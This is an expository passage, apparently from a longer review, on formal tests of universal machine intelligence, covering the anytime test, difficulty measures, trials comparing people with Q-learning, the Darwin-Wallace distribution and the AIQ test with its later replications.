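4. Change ξ to ξ + ξ · r/2.
5. Change τ to τ + τ/2 and return to step 2.
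6. Whenever the test stops, divide the sum of the recorded averages by the number of environments.

At a complexity of 8, an average reward of 0.5 raises the level to 10, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 6. The change depends on the size of the reward to prevent agents from gaming the test. If the step were fixed, an agent could score nearly 1 in an easy environment, score just below 0 in the next to return to the easy level, and average about 0.5 by repeating this.

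Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises complexity by 50%, and a reward of −2/3 undoes that increase. The trick then earns an average reward of 1/6. This is still positive, but the agent never meets the same environment twice, so it runs out of easy ones.

Each environment gets more time than the last. Suppose an agent needs 1 second for each action. The first 35 environments are too short for it to act, so it scores 0 in each, but together they take less than 3 seconds. If it then averages 0.5 over the next ten, its overall score after about 168 seconds is 5/45 = 0.11. The same ten results raise the complexity level about ninefold.

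The rule against stopping after a lucky start applies within each environment. It discards an agent's latest rewards in proportion to its idle time at the end, which also slightly penalizes slow agents. The 36th environment lasts about 1.46 seconds, so the agent has time for only one action. The rule keeps 1 · 1/1.46 rewards, which rounds down to 0.

### Whether speed belongs in the score

An agent that needs only a millisecond per action would miss 18 environments rather than 35. If it also averaged 0.5 in the rest, it would score 0.30 after the same 168 seconds. After 60 environments, or about 20 hours, the fast agent would score 0.35 and the slow one 0.21. The influence of speed shrinks slowly as the test goes on.

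Legg and Hutter left speed out of universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe quote their remark that efficiency is not part of the definition of intelligence, though not unimportant. Many psychologists would agree with Legg and Hutter, since they distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential on the grounds that dull people could not solve many hard problems even with unlimited time.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe answered that an interactive test takes place in real time, so it can hardly ignore how long the agent takes. They also thought a system that quickly finds a reasonable action, and improves it if given longer, is more adaptable than one that produces nothing for a long time. If the test ignores computing time, building an intelligent machine looks easier than it is, because searching through every possibility becomes an acceptable method.

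These are good reasons to measure speed, but weaker reasons to combine it with ability in a single score. A score of 0.11 could come from a slow, capable agent or a fast, mediocre one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe provided a second version of the algorithm that counts interactions instead of seconds, and suggested running both. An agent that does badly when timed and well when untimed is intelligent but slow. However, the untimed test of such an agent could take a very long time.

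Dowe and Hernández-Orallo considered simpler ways to include time. One was a deadline for each action, with a reward of 0 for missing it, but no single deadline suits every kind of agent. Another was to give each action a time slot of fixed length, which would make fast agents wait needlessly.

### An assumption about very complex environments

The final score is an average of rewards that does not take the complexity level into account. It can measure intelligence only if a capable agent keeps earning positive rewards however complex the environments become. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called this one of their key hypotheses, and they expected a person's score in an unlimited test to settle above 0 as complexity rose indefinitely.

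Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued that complex environments contain simple ones. For example, an environment might behave like one simple environment if the agent's first action is a, and like another if the agent starts with any other action. They suggested that the chance of reaching a given simple environment inside a large random one is similar to the chance of drawing it directly, so an agent that can exploit simple patterns would always find some. But they had not confirmed that this holds for Ktmax, and they listed convergence among the results still to prove.

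Suppose the assumption fails, and above some complexity an agent does no better than chance. The update rule then implies that its score drifts towards 0, whether that limit is 10 or 1,000. Above the limit its rewards average 0, so its successes no longer push the complexity level up. While complexity hovers around the limit, gains and losses must roughly cancel, which leaves an average at or slightly above 0 (a reward of about −0.18 undoes a reward of 0.2). If the environments at that level run out, the algorithm moves to harder ones, where the agent again averages 0.

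In a test of realistic length, the two limits would still give different scores. At an average reward of 0.5, a fast agent needs 11 environments to climb from complexity 1 to 10, and 31 to climb to 1,000. Its score after 45 environments would be about 0.12 if it earned nothing after reaching complexity 10, and about 0.34 if it earned nothing after reaching 1,000. Halving those scores would take another 45 environments, which would last more than 400 years because each environment lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. The problem mainly affects the claim that a longer test gives a better estimate of some fixed quantity.

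If the assumption is false, the complexity level an agent reaches would be a better measure than its average reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treated the level as extra information to help explain how the test had gone, and explicitly did not want it to be part of the definition of intelligence.

### Difficulty as the complexity of a policy

Hernández-Orallo later put difficulty at the centre of the measure, but he no longer equated it with the environment's complexity. In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo defined the difficulty of a task as the length of the shortest policy that does acceptably well in it:

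difficulty(μ) = min { length(π) : expected result of π in μ ≥ 1 − ε }

Results here lie between 0 and 1, and ε is the shortfall the tester will tolerate. An environment has low difficulty if some very short policy earns an acceptable result, even if the environment's own program is complex. Difficulty is lowest when a task rewards everything and infinite when it rewards nothing.

An agent's score at each level of difficulty is the weighted share of tasks in which it reaches the threshold, and its overall score is the sum across levels. This sum stays finite even if every level counts equally. For example, an agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot succeed in any task of difficulty above 80. If it succeeded in a task, its program would be an acceptable policy of 80 bits, so the task's difficulty would be at most 80. The measure therefore does not need to weight easy tasks much more heavily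 than hard ones. The score also no longer depends on small positive rewards at unlimited complexity, since results below the threshold add nothing to it.

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, used this definition to dispute the accepted account of how universal intelligence relates to the C-test. Legg and Hutter had written that one could view universal intelligence as generalizing the C-test from passive to active environments, and in 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had themselves described the C-test as a static precursor. But in the C-test, the program that generates a letter sequence is both the task and its solution, so the two have the same complexity, whereas in an interactive environment their complexities can differ greatly. The C-test also scored each level of difficulty separately and added the scores, with equal weights or with more weight on harder levels. Υ instead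 weights tasks by their complexity, halving the weight with each additional bit. Hernández-Orallo considered his own version the natural generalization of the C-test, and admitted that it looked trivial in hindsight.

The revised measure still depends on the reference machine. Infinitely many tasks can share the same difficulty, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Hernández-Orallo again weighted tasks by 2^(−K) within each level. If difficulty includes the policy's running time, the sum is also no longer guaranteed to be finite unless the tester limits the number of steps, because a short policy may solve a very hard task by running for an enormous time.

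Calculating difficulty also takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness pointed out that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had meant running more than 2 trillion programs, whereas they could run randomly drawn programs without knowing their complexity. Hernández-Orallo replied that a tester has to do this work only once, before anyone takes the test, and that this is better than giving every agent thousands of useless tasks.

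## Trials of the tests and the replies they drew

### Twenty people and Q-learning

The first trial with people used a much simpler test than the anytime algorithm. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave the same exercises to a program and to 20 people from a university department (PhD students, researchers and teachers). The program was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 1989. It keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and adjusts an entry after each reward.

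The test consisted of seven environments based on Λ, the class in which Good leaves positive rewards on a network of cells and Evil leaves negative ones. The first environment had three cells and lasted 20 steps. Each later one added a cell and ten steps, so the last had nine cells and 80 steps. The whole test took 350 steps, or a little over 20 minutes at an estimated four seconds per action. It did not adapt to the examinee. Good and Evil repeated a random sequence of moves, on average as long as the number of cells, instead of running programs in a Turing-complete language.

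Javier Insa-Cabrera's master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), describes the set-up in more detail. Rewards disappeared after one step, so an agent earned a reward only if it landed in the same cell as Good, and to do well it had to predict Good's next move. People saw the cells as coloured squares and the agents as neutral symbols, and had to work out which symbol was Good. The screen showed the latest reward but no running total, because a bad total might discourage some people and spur on others.

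People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, on a scale where random moves score 0. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead. The trial was therefore too small to show that the two were equal, but its results make a large human advantage on these exercises very unlikely.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also checked whether rewards fell as environments became more complex. They compressed the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and used the compressed length to estimate K. The correlation with reward was −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning, so complexity accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% of the variation in Q-learning's. When each network size was analysed separately, the correlation was significant at all seven sizes for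 Q-learning but at only two for people. One possible reason is that people remember earlier exercises, whereas Q-learning started each one afresh. The estimate of K was also crude, because a compression program can hardly shorten a sequence of three to nine moves, so the estimate probably reflected mainly the sequence's original length.

The test worked better when only programs took it. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo ran four agents for 10,000 steps per environment: Q-learning, a random agent, a follower that moves to Good's current cell if it can, and an "oracle" that knows where Good will go next. In one example with eight cells, the random agent averaged 0, the follower nearly 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83.

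Across 300 environments, only Q-learning's score fell clearly with complexity. The other three agents do not learn the pattern, so its complexity should not affect their scores. But the study's complexity formula multiplied the compressed length by the length of the pattern, so Q-learning's decline partly reflects the extra time it needs to learn longer patterns.

### Why the authors blamed their own test

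Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, let alone as intelligent as a university lecturer, so they concluded that their test was probably not general enough. Although the test was derived from a theory, it had failed in the same way as IQ tests had with the Perl program.

This reasoning assumes that one knows in advance who should score higher, which is awkward for researchers who wanted a formal measure to replace intuitions about intelligence. But it is hard to see how else to check a new measure. Anyone would reject a thermometer that gave ice and steam the same reading. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) later separated the question of whether a test is universal from whether it measures intelligence. They wrote that the prototype could still count as universal, since both people and programs had taken it, but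 that it "does not measure intelligence properly".

Several design choices helped Q-learning. The experimenters tried 400 combinations of its two settings on environments of this kind and kept the best, though they used runs of 10,000 steps, far longer than those in the test. Good and Evil never reacted to anything, and the environments contained no noise, so a table could cover most of what happened. There are only 18 possible arrangements of Good, Evil and the agent with three cells, and 648 with nine.

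Each exercise also had a new network and a new pattern, so people could hardly use what they had learned before. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues noted in their 2012 report on the prototype, Λone, that people ought to be better than a simple algorithm at carrying knowledge over. They had deliberately kept the environments simple, partly so that they could calculate the complexity. Longer exercises would not necessarily have helped people, who found some of the more complex patterns very difficult. Q-learning, by contrast, needs many interactions to perform at its best.

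The authors suspected a deeper problem with the universal distribution. They argued that, besides favoring simple patterns, it rules out rich interaction even in environments with high Kolmogorov complexity. They wanted more weight on environments that require social abilities or let an agent build on what it already knows.

The trial is weak evidence for this diagnosis because the experimenters did not draw programs from a universal distribution. Instead, they fixed the sizes of the networks, connected the cells at random and gave every possible move in a pattern the same probability. Their results apply to these particular environments, and a different sample might have suited people better.

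### Environments with other agents in them

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) also argued against the universal distribution on grounds that did not depend on the trial. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, they pointed out that a randomly generated environment has almost no chance of containing another agent, let alone an intelligent one. Using the distribution to evaluate intelligence, they suggested, might be like evaluating agents for life on Mars. They cited research in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks.

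Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their colleagues proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, which gives more weight to environments populated by other capable agents.

1. Draw an environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and put m agents in it, each drawn with probability 2^(−K(π)).
2. Let the agents interact with the environment. After each step, an agent whose average reward so far is R dies with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are constants.
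3. Replace every dead agent with a new one.
4. With a fixed probability c, replace the environment too, but keep the agents.

After i steps, the probability of an environment together with its population is

p_i(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) · q_i(π₁) · … · q_i(π_m)

where q_i(π) is the probability of agent π after i steps. At the start, q is just the universal distribution, and simple agents dominate. Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.001. An agent that always averages 1 then dies with probability 0.001 at each step, and one that always averages 0 dies with probability 0.051. After 100 steps, about 90% of the first kind are still alive, but only about 0.5% of the second.

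The process has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation. All agents have the same possible actions and observations, so only their behaviour matters. Because the environment changes, agents that can adapt have an advantage over those that specialize.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues thought the idea was enlightening but hard to apply. K is uncomputable, and the calculation would still be intractable with a computable substitute. The tester must also choose δ, ε, c, i, m and the reference machines, and each set of choices gives a different definition of intelligence.

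Another difficulty is that, without mutation, selection can only preserve agents that have already been drawn. An agent whose shortest program has 100 bits would turn up about once in 10^30 draws from the initial distribution. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) described a version that draws replacements from the previous generation's distribution. This makes successful agents more common but does not create better ones.

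As a practical alternative, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested building the test in stages. Testers would put existing AI agents into shared environments, keep those that scored well, and use them to populate the next, harder level. They acknowledged that a very intelligent agent might score badly among weak ones, and suggested reintroducing such agents at a higher level. The proposal also gives up one of the C-test's main attractions, a formula that determined how hard each item was. In a populated environment, difficulty depends on the other agents.

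More agents do not necessarily make an environment a better test of social ability. Insa Cabrera put Q-learning, the random agent, the follower and the oracle into the same environments, without making them share rewards. The follower and the oracle did as well as before, but Q-learning did worse. Its table now had to distinguish the positions of three more agents, which raised the number of possible arrangements in a nine-cell environment from 648 to 472,392. The other agents' positions did not affect its rewards, and a person might have ignored them.

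Insa-Cabrera and colleagues therefore designed experiments to separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their intelligence. In the competitive version, agents in the same cell split its reward. In the cooperative version, the agents pooled all their rewards. In the team version, each team pooled its rewards and competed against the other.

### Universal psychometrics

The report on the 2011 trial also named a possible new discipline, universal psychometrics, which would measure the cognitive abilities of people, animals, machines and any other subject. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo described a universal test as a single task with a different interface for each kind of subject. A fair interface must not add or hide information about the task. One of their examples is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. Others believed she was in a vegetative state until they realized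 she could spell out words by blinking. A test that required her to speak or press a button would have failed to measure her intelligence because she could not use the interface.

A tester does not know which interface or speed suits an unfamiliar subject. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a more universal test takes the best result over many configurations of less universal tests, and so has to adapt to the subject. However, the best of many noisy results tends to be too high, so subjects that try more configurations would gain an unfair advantage.

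They also gave a new description of the anytime test, saying that its result combines the complexity and speed the agent reaches. This description avoids assuming that capable agents keep earning rewards at any complexity, but it doesn't match the published algorithm, which averages rewards.

Universal psychometrics is meant to cover groups of agents, among other subjects. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), a master's thesis, sets out a framework for testing groups of AI agents on a variety of tasks. It examines how a group chooses a suitable problem and how its members specialize. The thesis treats specialization as an important way for a group to become more intelligent, in addition to adding members and making decisions jointly.

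### Legg and Veness's alternative

Legg and Veness had a different explanation for the result with people. They suspected that the environments had a simple random pattern structure, which suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that the environments did not come from a Turing-complete reference machine and so differed significantly from what universal intelligence is supposed to cover.

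Legg and Veness's own test, AIQ, generates programs in the language BF by drawing random symbols until it draws the one that ends the program. Each additional symbol makes a particular program less likely, so short programs come up more often without anyone calculating K. At each step, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and then an observation. AIQ scales the reward to between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computation steps to respond.

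In several respects, AIQ is close to what Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had recommended. It uses a finite sample, limits response times and drops the cap on total reward, because there is no practical way to know whether a program will stay within it. Legg and Veness reached the same zero baseline by running each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, rather than by requiring every environment to be balanced. If a program gives a reward of 100 whatever the agent does, the reversed run gives −100, and the two cancel out.

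AIQ also adapts, but its purpose, unlike the anytime test's, is to make the estimate more precise without changing what the test measures. It sorts programs into groups, runs more programs from the groups in which an agent's results vary most, and then corrects the average so that each group keeps its original weight.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. In episodes of 100,000 steps, they scored in the expected order:

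1. a random agent, with a score of 0
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores observations
3. basic Q-learning
4. Q(λ), a more elaborate version of Q-learning
5. HLQ(λ), Hutter and Legg's version, which sets its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that Veness had helped to develop

In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the environment takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

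This result is encouraging, but the trial was easier than the one with people. All six agents were programs, and the expected order mostly ran from simpler to more sophisticated designs. Λone had also ranked programs sensibly, and failed only when people took part. Nobody could give AIQ to people in the same form, because at four seconds per action a single episode of 100,000 steps would take more than 110 hours. Legg and Veness accepted that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. An experiment can only show that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

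### Repeating AIQ

Ondřej Vadinský, of the University of Economics in Prague, later repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. Vadinský (2016) reported in slides from a talk, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, that the scores of Freq and the three versions of Q-learning were within 1.5 points of the originals. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in episodes of 1,000 steps and 4.3 points lower in episodes of 100,000. Legg and Veness had not published their exact settings for MC-AIXI, so the two experiments may have tested somewhat different agents.

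An agent's settings strongly affect its score. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI in the longest episodes. Those that planned only one step ahead averaged about 40, and those that looked further ahead averaged about 49. One group of 16 configurations averaged only 27. He found pronounced differences between configurations of the same agent and smaller overall differences between agents. A ranking therefore depends partly on how much effort went into tuning each agent.

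In Vadinský's experiments, larger numbers of possible actions lowered the scores of every agent except Freq and changed the ranking. This also contradicted Legg and Veness, who had reported much the same results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, apart from slower learning. Vadinský suggested that the agents' settings might have been too finely tuned to five symbols. He also planned to look for types of programs that make uninformative tests, such as those that base the reward only on chance or overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had wanted to exclude such environments from the start.

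In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged AIQ to be reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine, sensitive to its settings and perhaps not complex enough. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still considered it the most suitable practical test available.

Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, applied AIQ to two deep reinforcement learning methods, VPG and PPO, which train a neural network to choose actions. With little training, the scores differed widely, and PPO learned faster than VPG. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning. Vadinský and Zeman took these findings as a sign that the test is useful. But the similar maximum scores could also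 mean that most of the BF programs are too simple for a neural network to have any advantage over the table Q-learning uses.
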